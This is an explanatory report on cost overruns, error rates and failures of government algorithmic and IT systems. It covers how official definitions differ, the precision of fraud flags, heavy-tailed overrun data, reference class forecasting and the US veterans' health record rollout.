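# Cost, Schedule and Failure Records of Large Public Sector AI and Algorithmic Systems

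## What is a public sector algorithmic system, and what do its records measure?

A public sector algorithmic system is software that a government body uses to inform or carry out its work. It applies either rules that people wrote or patterns that a computer found in past data. Such systems help to set benefit payments, pick tax returns for inspection, rank applicants for housing and keep patients' records. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) traces the idea to operations research and to RAND, a think tank founded in 1948 to advise the US Air Force, whose analysts later took their methods into American cities. Agencies now use data to sort and score individuals, whereas planners of that era mostly used it to set policy for whole populations.

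An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes an official decision about a person. It may follow fixed rules or use a learned model, and software that only gives an official a score to read before deciding can also qualify. Large government IT projects, such as health record programmes, are part of the same subject because official decisions depend on them and because much of what is known about cost and delay comes from their records.

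### Five kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Lawmakers or officials set the conditions, programmers turn them into code, and the same facts always produce the same answer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes a system that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulation requires it.

Data matching compares records held by different bodies to find people whose entries disagree. The Canadian guide lists tools that show an officer information from several sources, including tools that use "fuzzy" matching, which treats near-identical entries as the same. A benefits office might compare the income a claimant declared with the income an employer reported. A mismatch is a reason to check, since the entries may cover different months or different people.

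A learned risk score is a number or rank estimating how likely a person or case is to have some property. A training procedure finds patterns in past cases and produces a model that scores new ones, so nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California, uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services in the next year, so that the county can house them first. Levy and colleagues point out that using cost as the target is a choice. Young people who cost little now but would suffer more over a lifetime may rank lower, even if the prediction is accurate.

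Generative AI produces text, code or images in response to a request. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives the example of a tool that summarises public responses to a consultation for officials who then make decisions. In the United States, more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major general-purpose chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, according to a budget official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

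An AI agent is a generative model that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. In a hypothetical permit office, an agent might read an application, look up the address in the land register, email the applicant for a missing document and update the file. Each step builds on the one before, so a misread address could reach the file and the applicant before any official checked it.

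### Why official definitions disagree

A New York City task force could not agree on what should count as an automated decision system. Local Law 49 of 2018 defined these systems as computerised implementations of algorithms that make decisions or assist in making them, and set up the task force to recommend how the city should manage them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) observed that, read literally, the law might cover an employee using a spreadsheet formula to add up figures. Some members wanted to keep the broad definition because a narrower one could exclude tools that deserved scrutiny. Others thought it would draw attention away from the systems the law was meant for and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. After many months without agreeing on an alternative, the members turned to criteria for ranking systems by priority.

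The city was reluctant to provide data on the systems it was using, which left few cases to discuss and, as Levy and colleagues note, kept the argument abstract. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Albert Fox Cahn, a former member, recalling a debate about whether procedures written on paper, such as the police department's patrol guide, also automate discretion. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) complained that the final report offered little information on actual use, and joined other critics in publishing a "shadow report".

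Other governments define these systems differently because their rules serve different purposes. The European Union's AI Act regulates a technology, so its definition depends on how the software works. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, a system must infer how to produce its outputs. This excludes standard spreadsheets and systems that only follow rules set by people. Canada's directive protects people who are subject to administrative decisions, so the test is whether the software assists or replaces human judgment. The British standard exists to inform the public, and it covers tools that use "complex algorithms" and either significantly influence decisions with public effect or deal directly with the public.

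The table applies each test to three tools that a benefits office might use on a claim.

| Test | Spreadsheet sum | Rules officials devised from their own judgment | Fraud score trained on past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 49 | Arguably in | In | In |
| EU AI Act | Out | Out, if the software only executes them | In |
| Canada's directive | Out, as a calculation | In | In |
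| UK transparency standard | Out, unless "complex" | Depends on "complex" | In |

Even the last column is open to dispute. The Commission's guidelines list logistic regression, a long-established statistical method used in many simple risk scores, among the optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* reads that exclusion narrowly and argues that the method is covered when it helps to decide who is eligible for public assistance.

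In the United States, federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, meaning those where AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. FedScoop found that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact in 2025 and then determined that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the list, called the test "extremely narrow". A count of public sector AI therefore depends on the definition used, and a faulty benefit formula can fall outside an AI law no matter how many people it affects.

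### Baselines, overruns and whole-life cost

A baseline is the approved cost, date and scope against which officials later measure a project. The overrun is the amount by which actual cost or time exceeds the baseline, as a share of the baseline. If an agency approves a system at £100 million and three years, then finishes it for £150 million in four and a half, cost and time have both overrun by 50%. If ministers had approved a new baseline of £140 million halfway through, the cost overrun against that baseline would be 7%, so readers need to know a baseline's date to interpret an overrun figure.

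Whole-life cost is the cost of building, running and closing a system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, includes past, present and future costs to the government and its contractors, from inception to disposal, in *Including All Costs in a Life Cycle Cost Estimate*. If the plan for the invented system also included £20 million a year to run it for ten years and £10 million to close it, its planned whole-life cost was £310 million. The extra £50 million is 16% of that, compared with 50% of the planned build cost. Officials also produce budget estimates, rough early estimates and independent estimates, several of which appear in GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates*, so two figures prepared in good faith for one project can differ widely. A few extreme overruns can also dominate an average across projects.

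A project can meet its baseline for cost, date and scope even if the finished system hurts people, for example by wrongly accusing them. A late or over-budget project can also produce a useful service. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the Warm Home Discount tool, which automatically issues energy bill rebates to people who might never have applied. Such a tool would have been useful even if it had arrived a year late.

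### Four outcomes that "failure" blurs together

An overrun means that a project exceeded its budget or schedule. A cancellation is a decision to stop a project, either before or after the system goes live. It can be the right decision, since closing a bad project early saves the money not yet spent. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026), which oversees the UK government's major projects portfolio, recorded 42 projects leaving the portfolio in 2025-26. Seven of them closed early, and 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives.

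Malfunction means that software does something other than what its designers specified, such as dropping records, miscalculating a payment or going offline. Harm means that people lose money, liberty, care or a fair hearing because of how an institution used the system. Either can occur alone. An outage that staff notice and repair overnight may hurt nobody. At Stanford Medical Center, which is outside government, the rules for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right", but Levy and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that it had worked exactly as its makers had decided it should.

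### Precision, and why a good test can accuse the wrong people

For systems that flag people, the most useful single measure of error is precision, the share of flagged cases that have the property the system looks for. A false positive is a wrongly flagged case.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 benefit claimants, 2% are ineligible, and a test flags 80% of the ineligible claimants and 5% of the eligible ones. It correctly flags 16,000 of the 20,000 ineligible claimants and misses 4,000. It also wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 eligible claimants. The test's precision is therefore 16,000 divided by 65,000, or about 25%, which means about three in four flagged people are eligible.

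The result surprises people because 80% and 5% sound like the marks of a good test. The eligible group is 49 times larger than the ineligible one, so a small error rate among the eligible produces more flags than a high success rate among the ineligible. In general, if *p* is the share of ineligible claimants, *s* the share of them that the test catches and *f* the share of eligible claimants that it wrongly flags, then

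precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every ineligible claimant would raise precision only to 29%, while cutting the share of eligible claimants wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. The original test would reach 64% in a group where 10% of claimants are ineligible, so precision measured in one population doesn't reliably predict precision in another.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading here. The test classifies 94.7% of claimants correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would reach 98%. Precision does not count the 4,000 ineligible people the test missed, and investigators who open only flagged cases will never learn that number. The harm depends on what follows a flag. The 49,000 people wrongly flagged may face only a delay if an officer checks the file first, but they lose income they are entitled to if payments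 stop automatically.

### Who keeps the records, and what they leave out

Project registers give the widest view of cost and time. In March 2026 the British government's major projects portfolio held 189 projects with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion. Of these, 22 projects worth £42.5 billion were classed as information and communications technology, but many others have large digital parts, so the category understates the amount of software. Across the portfolio, 29 projects were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt. The ratings estimate the chance of delivering a project's objectives to time and cost. The senior official in charge of a project supplies its rating unless NISTA has supported or reviewed the project within six months. BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026) reports that a red rating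 points to major problems with a project's definition, schedule, budget, quality or benefits, a list that does not include harm to the public. In April 2026 the government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects and left the assurance of the others to departments.

AI registers list uses rather than projects. The American register held 3,611 entries from 56 agencies for 2025, a 105% rise on the year before according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop puts the rise at nearly 70%, which implies a larger count for 2024. Both percentages reflect changes in reporting as well as growth in use. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to report research uses that it had previously left out. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not contribute to the register.

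The instructions to agencies also limit what the American list can show about failure. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to list a retired system for one year, after which they may drop it. On the form, agencies give expected benefits and, for high-impact systems in full use, state whether they have tested the system and offer an appeal. The form has no field for cost, measured error rate, number of people affected or reason for retirement. Under Britain's standard, departments should keep a retired tool's record and mark it as retired, but they need not record a tool that never reached a pilot, so early cancellations do not appear.

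Audit offices investigate in more depth, and their staff can demand documents. GAO publishes a guide for measuring a programme against its approved baseline and judging whether the original estimate was sound. But audit offices can examine only a selection. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covered 11 agencies. Auditors also depend on what departments disclose. *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (2026), from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office in Australia, reports that the office's earlier reviews found public reporting on major projects neither consistent nor transparent.

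Courts and public inquiries produce the fullest accounts of harm, often with sworn evidence. But courts hear only disputes that someone can afford to bring and that are not settled first, and they rule on whether an act was lawful, which may leave the error rate unknown. Governments usually call inquiries after a scandal, so inquiry reports explain the worst cases but give little idea of how common they are. Journalists find systems that are missing from registers and ask questions that official forms leave out; NASA gave its explanation in response to a reporter's question. They have less reason to write about software that works. Researchers can compare many systems with a consistent method, but nobody has a full count of the systems in use, and agencies and vendors often withhold the data that researchers need. In 2021, Levy and colleagues described empirical work on the effects of these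 systems as still nascent.

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is lawful, safe and fit for its use. It can happen before launch, through testing and impact assessment, or afterwards, through monitoring and audit. Project officials often use the word more narrowly, for reviews of whether a project will finish on time and within budget. A system can pass all of these reviews before anyone has counted its false positives.

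## How often do large government IT projects run over cost and time?

A typical government IT project finishes close to its approved cost and several months late. Almost all of the extra spending comes from a minority of projects with very large overruns. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from one research group, led by the Oxford professor Bent Flyvbjerg, so its samples and methods need a close look. Official portfolio data from Britain and Australia are more recent, but they mainly record officials' confidence in unfinished projects.

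### The two main datasets

In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) analysed 1,355 public sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The data came from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by GAO and its counterparts abroad, and agencies' own project documents. The median project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

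Eighteen percent of the projects exceeded their budgets by more than 25%. Most risk models assume a bell curve, which would put fewer than 1% of projects that far over budget. These outliers had a median cost overrun of 130% and a median delay of 41%. Standard software produced outliers more often than custom software (26% against 18%), although buyers tend to think it is easier to install. Each extra year of project length added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

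The median of zero is also hard to interpret because about half of public sector IT projects suffered budget cuts, averaging 75%, in the four years before the study. A project cut that deeply can finish far below its first budget while delivering a fraction of what ministers approved, and a cost record alone can't distinguish it from a project that did the whole job for less money. The meaning of "estimate" can also be unclear. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) found that the software textbooks and research papers they reviewed often used the term "effort estimate" without making its meaning clear. An overrun against a most likely cost means something different from an overrun against a price that a supplier bid to win the work.

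A year earlier, the same two researchers had reported a higher average. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found a mean overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. One in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. According to the full article, 92% of the projects, or about 1,353, were public. The two studies therefore probably share most of their data and do not independently confirm each other.

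A later study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covered far more projects, most of them much smaller. Its data included 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with a total cost of $56.5 billion. Of these, 2,653 came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and 2,739 came from 29 companies, some of them consultancies that held records for many clients. Among the 4,677 projects whose estimated and actual costs could be compared, the median project cost exactly what was estimated, while the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate overall and 2.1 times in the public sector.

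In that paper, 26.5% of the observations are in the extreme tail, meaning projects that cost more than twice their estimates. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that this is a share of only the projects that overran. Of all 4,677 projects, 1,870 (40%) cost more than estimated and 495 (10.6%) cost more than double their estimates.

### How a power law works

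A heavy tail is a distribution in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. A power law is one formula for such a tail. Let *x* be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, and let *x*₀ be the point where the tail begins. Among projects in the tail, the share with a ratio above *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*a*).

The exponent *a* sets how quickly extreme cases thin out, and a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write the same law as a density,

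f(*x*) = ((α − 1) / *x*₀) · (*x* / *x*₀)^(−α),

where α equals *a* + 1. Their best fit starts at *x*₀ = 2 with α = 2.3, so *a* is 1.3. On that curve, 41% of the projects that more than double in cost also exceed four times their estimates. About 12% exceed ten times and 5% exceed twenty times. Each doubling of the ratio removes 59% of the remaining projects, no matter how far out the counting starts, a property that *Double Whammy* (2013) calls scale invariance. Under a bell curve the remaining share falls faster and faster, and a tenfold overrun would practically never happen.

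Such a tail has a finite average only if *a* is greater than 1. If its projects are sorted into bands of two to four times the estimate, four to eight, eight to sixteen, and so on, each band's costs are twice as high as those of the band before, and it holds 2^(−*a*) times as many projects. Its contribution to the average therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−*a*). With *a* = 1.3 that factor is 0.81, so the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. The average project in the tail then costs *x*₀ · *a* / (*a* − 1), or about 8.7 times its estimate. The 2022 paper does not state this average in its main text, but it follows from the fitted curve. With *a* = 1 every band adds the same amount, and below 1 each band adds more than the last, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. In the density form the same threshold is α = 2, so comparing papers requires checking which exponent each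 one uses.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a later study by Flyvbjerg's group, compares 23 types of project and finds that IT is the only one with an exponent *a* at or below the threshold of 1. *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival's newsletter summary of the study, gives the IT estimate as 0.92, from 5,360 projects. About 41% of IT projects went over budget, against 97% of nuclear power projects, but the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half had an average overrun of 453%. Those projects alone contribute about 82 percentage points (18% × 453%) to the mean overrun, which is almost exactly the whole mean in the 2022 sample. If the two samples are alike, the other four fifths of projects cost, on average, what was estimated.

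| Study | Projects | Share over estimate | Extreme group | Overrun in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 | Not given | One in six | 200% (mean) |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,355 | 28% | 18%, over by more than 25% | 130% (median) |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 | 40% | 10.6%, more than doubled | About 770% (mean implied by the fit) |
| *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* | 5,360 | 41% | 18%, over by more than 50% | 453% (mean) |

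An infinite mean in the fitted curve means that the average of past projects keeps jumping as new extremes arrive, so a planner cannot rely on that average. The cost of any actual project is still finite, because governments cancel projects and budgets run out.

### What a heavy tail does to a contingency budget

The estimates in the 2022 sample typically included a contingency budget, money held back for overruns, of at most 15%. Based on the 10.6% share and the fitted curve, an agency would need a reserve of about 110% of the estimate to have a 90% chance of covering a project's full cost, about 260% for a 95% chance, and about 1,100% for a 99% chance.

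A treasury can hold one reserve for its whole portfolio, so that money not needed by projects on budget covers overruns on others. No treasury would set aside eleven times the estimate for every project. Pooling still helps when *a* is 1.3, though less than it would if overruns followed a bell curve. On the 2022 fit, a portfolio with ten times as many projects should have a largest overrun about six times as big. If *a* were 0.92, pooling would increase the reserve needed per project by roughly a fifth with each tenfold increase in the number of projects.

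Capping the loss on each project then matters more than enlarging the reserve. Percival recommends delivering systems in modules and authorising "kill-switches" in advance. These are a form of stop rule, a preset condition under which officials halt a project. Officials would have to be willing to halt a project even after spending a good deal on it.

### Why the tail might exist, and how far to trust it

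Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail of very large overruns to connections between components. A fault in one component forces changes in those that depend on it, which in turn affect others. Large health record programmes, such as the one for US veterans, seem especially exposed because they join many existing systems.

To test whether cascading overruns could produce such a tail, the team simulated projects with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half of the components had no dependents, but one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, the program picked a component at random, gave it an overrun of up to 280 units, and passed the same overrun to every component downstream. The total costs followed a power law with α = 2.5, but only above 28.7 times the planned cost, far beyond where the tail begins in the real data. The simulation shows that cascades can produce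 a tail of this kind, but not that they did so in real projects, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism empirically. They also took the 280 limit from the worst case in their own data and made every affected component suffer the full overrun, so their assumptions partly determined the result.

The sample probably understates the risk of overruns and failure for two reasons. Only 29 of the 367 firms the team approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects better. The data also leave out terminated projects, such as a British one to change how 17 million people collected their benefits at post offices, for which the government awarded a £1 billion contract in 1996. Budzier and Flyvbjerg recount that when the government abandoned the project in May 1999, it was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget. It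 had delivered none of the planned service.

The 2022 sample contains 5,392 projects, but most were small, so it is weaker evidence for a power law among very large government projects than the total implies. The median estimate was only $0.7 million, and the most extreme ratio came from a small workflow project whose cost rose from $1,500 to $425,000. A $130 million project would have to cost $36 billion to match that ratio. The team split the sample into three groups by size and found no significant difference between their tails, but the mean estimate across all projects was $6.6 million, so the largest third cannot have averaged more than about $20 million.

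The evidence for a heavy tail looks solid, but the claim that the mean overrun is infinite is much less secure. The paper's tests did not reject a power law (p = 0.18 and 0.27) but did reject a lognormal curve (p = 0.02 and 0.03), which also has a long tail but always has a finite mean. However, the head-to-head comparison that favoured the power law used every project above its estimate, while the best power-law fit starts at twice the estimate. The exponent α also depends on where the tail starts. It is 3.2 when the tail starts at 1 and 2.3 when it starts at 2, and it drops below 2 only for starting points between about 7 and 19, a region with around a hundred projects on the fitted curve. The paper's claim of an infinite mean rests on that region.

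### The Standish success rates

A bleaker and widely known set of figures comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm whose "Chaos" reports have sorted IT projects into successful, challenged and failed since the 1990s. The Belfer Center's 2020 blog post *Government tech projects fail by default* cites Standish for the claim that only 13% of government technology projects over $6 million succeed, and uses that figure to support the conclusion in its title.

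Budzier and Flyvbjerg say that academic research has debunked the early Standish findings, which showed almost no success among projects above $6 million. Surveys and case studies of whole IT portfolios found no sign of such widespread failure, and critics objected that Standish was not open about how it collected its data. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also cite a 2010 finding by Eveleens and Verhoef that using the Standish definitions harms an organisation. The definitions judge a project largely by whether it stays within its original estimates, so managers can raise the success rate by padding every estimate, which ties up money unnecessarily. A project that served the public well would still miss the top category if it cost 5% more than planned.

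The success rates Flyvbjerg reports depend heavily on how success is defined. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports from a book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner that 91.5% of big projects of all kinds go over budget, over schedule or both, and that fewer than 1% meet their budget and schedule and deliver the promised benefits. Yet about 60% of the IT projects in the 2022 sample met their cost estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite a US Department of Defense report that 35% of its IT projects were within budget in fiscal year 2020. These rates cover different projects and define success differently, so none of them gives the chance that a particular government system will work.

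### What official ratings add

Most projects in Britain's major projects portfolio were rated amber in March 2026, meaning that success looks feasible but significant issues need attention. Each rating is based on the assumption that the project's current risks remain unchanged. A red rating "does not mean failure", according to NISTA, and projects often receive one early, while officials are still working out scope and cost. The 18% of projects rated red is therefore the share that needs urgent attention, not a failure rate.

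The 42 projects that left the portfolio in 2025-26 are a closer guide to outcomes. Of these, 26 reported delivering their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion and one made way for another project. Excluding the last two groups, 26 of 33 projects (79%) reported delivering their objectives. Only three of the 42 were rated red when they left, so at least four of the seven early closures were not rated red at the time. A minister may close a well-run project because priorities have changed, which a delivery rating does not predict.

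The UK figures are also a poor measure of overruns. A project described as having "delivered its objectives" may have met a baseline that officials had revised several times. NISTA began reporting costs in real terms in 2026 and warns that these values are not directly comparable with those from earlier years, so readers can't measure cost growth by comparing that year's report with the previous one.

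Australia's figures are more encouraging but have similar problems. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) reported on 103 active digital projects with a total budget of A$9.7 billion, including A$5.9 billion for digital technology. In the two most important tiers, 60% of projects had medium-high or high delivery confidence, the same share as the year before. Those projects accounted for 69.5% of the budget, up from 52.9%, and no project had a low rating. Ten continuing projects rose from medium or lower to the top two ratings, while ten others fell from the top two to medium or lower.

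The Australian Government states that all 18 closed projects achieved their intended outcomes. Yet some of them spent less than half their budgets, and one reason given is that officials closed a project after early work found the proposed solution was not viable. Closing it early may well have been right, but it means the 18 include a project that did not deliver the proposed system. The reported changes to closed projects' budgets and end dates are also measured against the previous year's report, so they leave out any earlier slippage.

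Self-reported confidence ratings can still help a central team decide which projects to examine, and a sudden fall can prompt a review at a stage gate, where a project needs approval to enter its next phase. But officials who rate their own projects have a reason to be optimistic, and they may not know about a fault that appears only when the parts are combined. To judge the ratings' accuracy, a government would have to record each one and later check what share of the green, amber and red projects met their original baselines. NISTA now uses an AI tool, the Early Warning System, to flag projects that may turn red. It describes the tool as helpful but gives no figure for its precision.

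These portfolios do not show whether AI projects do better or worse than other IT projects. NISTA sorts projects into infrastructure, transformation, military capability and ICT, so a risk-scoring system within a benefits reform could count as transformation. Australia sorts its ratings by tier. The main project types in the 2022 study were supply chain, enterprise planning and personnel systems, all completed before generative AI arrived. Any overrun rate quoted for government AI from these sources is therefore a rate for government IT in general.

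### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting sets a new project's budget and schedule using the results of similar finished projects, called the reference class. It is based on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the "outside view". People who forecast from a project's own details tend to imagine it going to plan, while the record of similar projects includes problems that nobody foresaw.

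Suppose a tax office plans a £50 million case management system. The planner first collects, say, 20 completed case management systems with records of both approved and final cost, divides each final cost by the approved cost, and sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. If the tenth ratio is 1.0 and the sixteenth is 1.5, about half of the projects cost no more than planned and 80% cost no more than 1.5 times the plan. A £50 million budget would then have about an even chance of being enough, and a £75 million budget about an 80% chance. The office sets its budget according to how much risk it will accept. The planner can repeat the exercise with durations, and should adjust the estimates only for a documented difference between the new project and the completed ones.

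The method spread through public works before there was much evidence about it. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005 and urged planners to use it in addition to traditional methods. In *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a study of an Australian road authority, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) noted that there was little empirical evidence on its accuracy. They also observed that organisations tend to blend it with older practices, such as adding a fixed contingency. This blending makes it hard to tell which part improved an estimate.

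Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference class forecasting directly in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. Using data from real projects, they found that it forecast both cost and time better than common alternatives, including computer simulation of project risks. However, in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of the research, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues say that questions remain about the method's validity, applicability and limits. Neither the road study nor this test settles whether the method improves estimates for large government IT projects.

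Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that small samples miss extreme overruns. On the 2022 figures, about 1.3% of IT projects cost more than ten times their estimates, so a reference class of 20 projects has a 77% chance of containing none of them. Its planner would then see no sign that such an outcome was possible. The method can therefore correct ordinary optimism with a modest class, but it needs hundreds of projects to give useful information about extreme overruns.

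A forecast also depends on which past projects are in the reference class. A sponsor who wants approval can leave out unfavorable cases, and an honest planner may not know which features make two projects alike. Servranckx asked project managers in Belgium and Italy to rank the properties that identify similar projects, then examined how six of those properties affected forecast accuracy. For a government system, size and sector are obvious properties to match, but the number of older systems it must connect to may matter as much if the cascade explanation is right.

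Officials often object that their project has no precedent. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that projects whose own staff called them unique were three times as likely to become extreme outliers. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) reports that among 219 IT projects, overruns were larger where managers thought their project was unusual. Some of those projects may have been harder, so the belief need not have caused the overrun. The same article describes a Swedish official who needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants, a task with almost no history. The official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming decommissioning would be riskier. The nuclear industry could start paying into a fund at once, and the government could raise the payments as it learned more.

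## What happened to the big health record programmes?

Electronic health records are among the hardest systems for a government to replace, because clinicians use them at almost every appointment and hospitals must keep treating patients while the software changes. The US military finished installing a commercial record system called Millennium in March 2024. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been installing the same product since 2020, and 19 of its roughly 170 medical centres now use it. The Swedish region of Västra Götaland halted Millennium three days after switching it on. England's National Programme for IT began in 2002, and ministers dismantled it in 2011 without achieving its main aim.

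### Three abandoned attempts at the VA

VA cares for more than 9 million veterans and keeps their records in VistA, a system it developed piecemeal over more than 30 years. GAO reported that about 130 versions of VistA existed and that programme officials could not fully define the system. VA therefore has to replace all those versions without a complete description of them. VistA is also expensive to keep, at about $2.3 billion for the system and related activities over fiscal years 2015 to 2017.

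VA started trying to modernise VistA in 2001. In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026), Carol Harris, who directs GAO's work on information technology, told a House committee about three failed efforts: HealtheVet, the integrated Electronic Health Record and VistA Evolution. VA abandoned them over concerns about planning, high costs and undelivered capabilities. According to Nextgov's *VA Wasted $1.1 Billion on Failed IT Projects in Six Years* (2017), GAO found that VA had spent roughly $1.1 billion in six years on upgrades that it scrapped in June 2017. Fifteen contractors received about two thirds of the money. VA chose one of them, Cerner, the maker of Millennium, for the fourth attempt without competition.

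VA chose Millennium because the military was already installing it, and a shared system would let a service member's record carry over to VA without anyone converting or reconciling data. VA signed the contract in May 2018 and planned to install the system in all its hospitals within about a decade. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

### Six hospitals in three and a half years

The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to review the programme, then added four sites between March and June 2022. In April 2023 it halted the rollout, which it called a "reset", because veterans and clinicians were still reporting problems with the system. It made one exception, a centre in North Chicago that VA runs jointly with the military, which went live in March 2024.

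The most serious faults were hard for staff to notice. VA's internal watchdog, the inspector general, reported in July 2022 that the software in Spokane had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to an "unknown queue". The software put orders there when it could not match them to a valid destination. It did not alert the clinicians, so a missing referral or test could go unnoticed until the patient got worse. VA's own reviewers linked the fault to harm in 149 patients. In 2024 the inspector general found that a scheduling error in the system, together with inadequate mental health care, had contributed to the death of a patient in Columbus, Ohio.

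Testing before launch did not predict these problems. In February 2021 GAO urged VA to postpone new sites until it had dealt with every critical or high-severity test finding. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that the four hospitals added in 2022 went live with no such findings unresolved. Clinicians then reported patient safety and reliability problems at the live sites, and VA stopped the rollout within a year. The test results showed that VA had resolved the faults the testers found, but they were a weaker guide to how the software would behave with thousands of staff and patients.

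GAO therefore asked in May 2023 for an independent operational assessment, in which an outside body checks how well the system works for its users in a real hospital. VA had dropped an earlier plan for one. In November 2024 VA officials told GAO that the department had not approved funding for it, and pointed to other independent checks such as end-user testing. By August 2026 VA still had no plan to carry out the assessment.

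Reliability improved during the reset. Evans (2025), the programme's acting executive director, told Congress that 10 of the 12 months of fiscal year 2025 had no system-wide outage. Oracle's systems also met their contractual target of 95% "incident-free time" for 21 months in a row, most recently scoring 95.93%. But that target allows 36 hours of incidents in a 30-day month, and the latest score corresponds to about 29 hours. Since most months had no full outage, much of that time was presumably partial failure or slow running. Only six sites were using the system during this period.

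Staff opinion improved more slowly. In VA's September 2024 survey, 1,247 of 1,670 users (75%) disagreed that the system made them as efficient as possible, though this was better than in 2022. VA had made over 1,500 configuration changes by June 2024, but about 1,800 change requests were still open in February 2025. The survey question was about efficiency, so it can't show whether care had become safer.

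### The restart in Michigan

VA resumed the rollout in April 2026 at four Michigan hospitals at once (Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit and Saginaw). Evans had argued that grouping hospitals was more efficient and let them share good practice. Harris warned, according to Healthcare Dive, that testing four sites at once would take a "tremendous amount" of resources and that handling problems at several of them would be risky. Nine more sites followed, and all 13 hospitals planned for 2026 were live by the end of October, whereas the six earlier sites had taken three and a half years.

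Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, told lawmakers that the restart had gone "flawlessly" but that the department would have to go back and fix problems at the first sites, according to Nextgov's *EHR restart was 'phenomenal' despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026). He credits standardisation, as about 90% of the Oracle product is now the same at every VA hospital. That is a plausible reason for the faster pace, since each local variation adds work to design, test and teach.

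The evidence on how well the new sites work comes mostly from VA. Its deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, described 15 "return to normal" measures, including emergency department throughput, surgeries and outpatient visits. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November 2026, reports that, according to VA officials, the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets. It also reports that a survey of user satisfaction was unfinished. GAO had not checked whether the measures were valid or the data reliable, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026).

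Most of the measures Lawrence named count volume, and a hospital can return to its usual number of appointments while individual referrals go missing. Oliverio, in *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*, describes a September 2026 hearing at which a congressman raised reports that VA had cancelled referrals for about 300 dermatology patients, some with cancer, after a hospital adopted the system. VA's chief medical officer could not explain what had happened and asked for details. If the reports are accurate, the fault resembles the one in Spokane, and Lawrence's measures would probably not reveal it.

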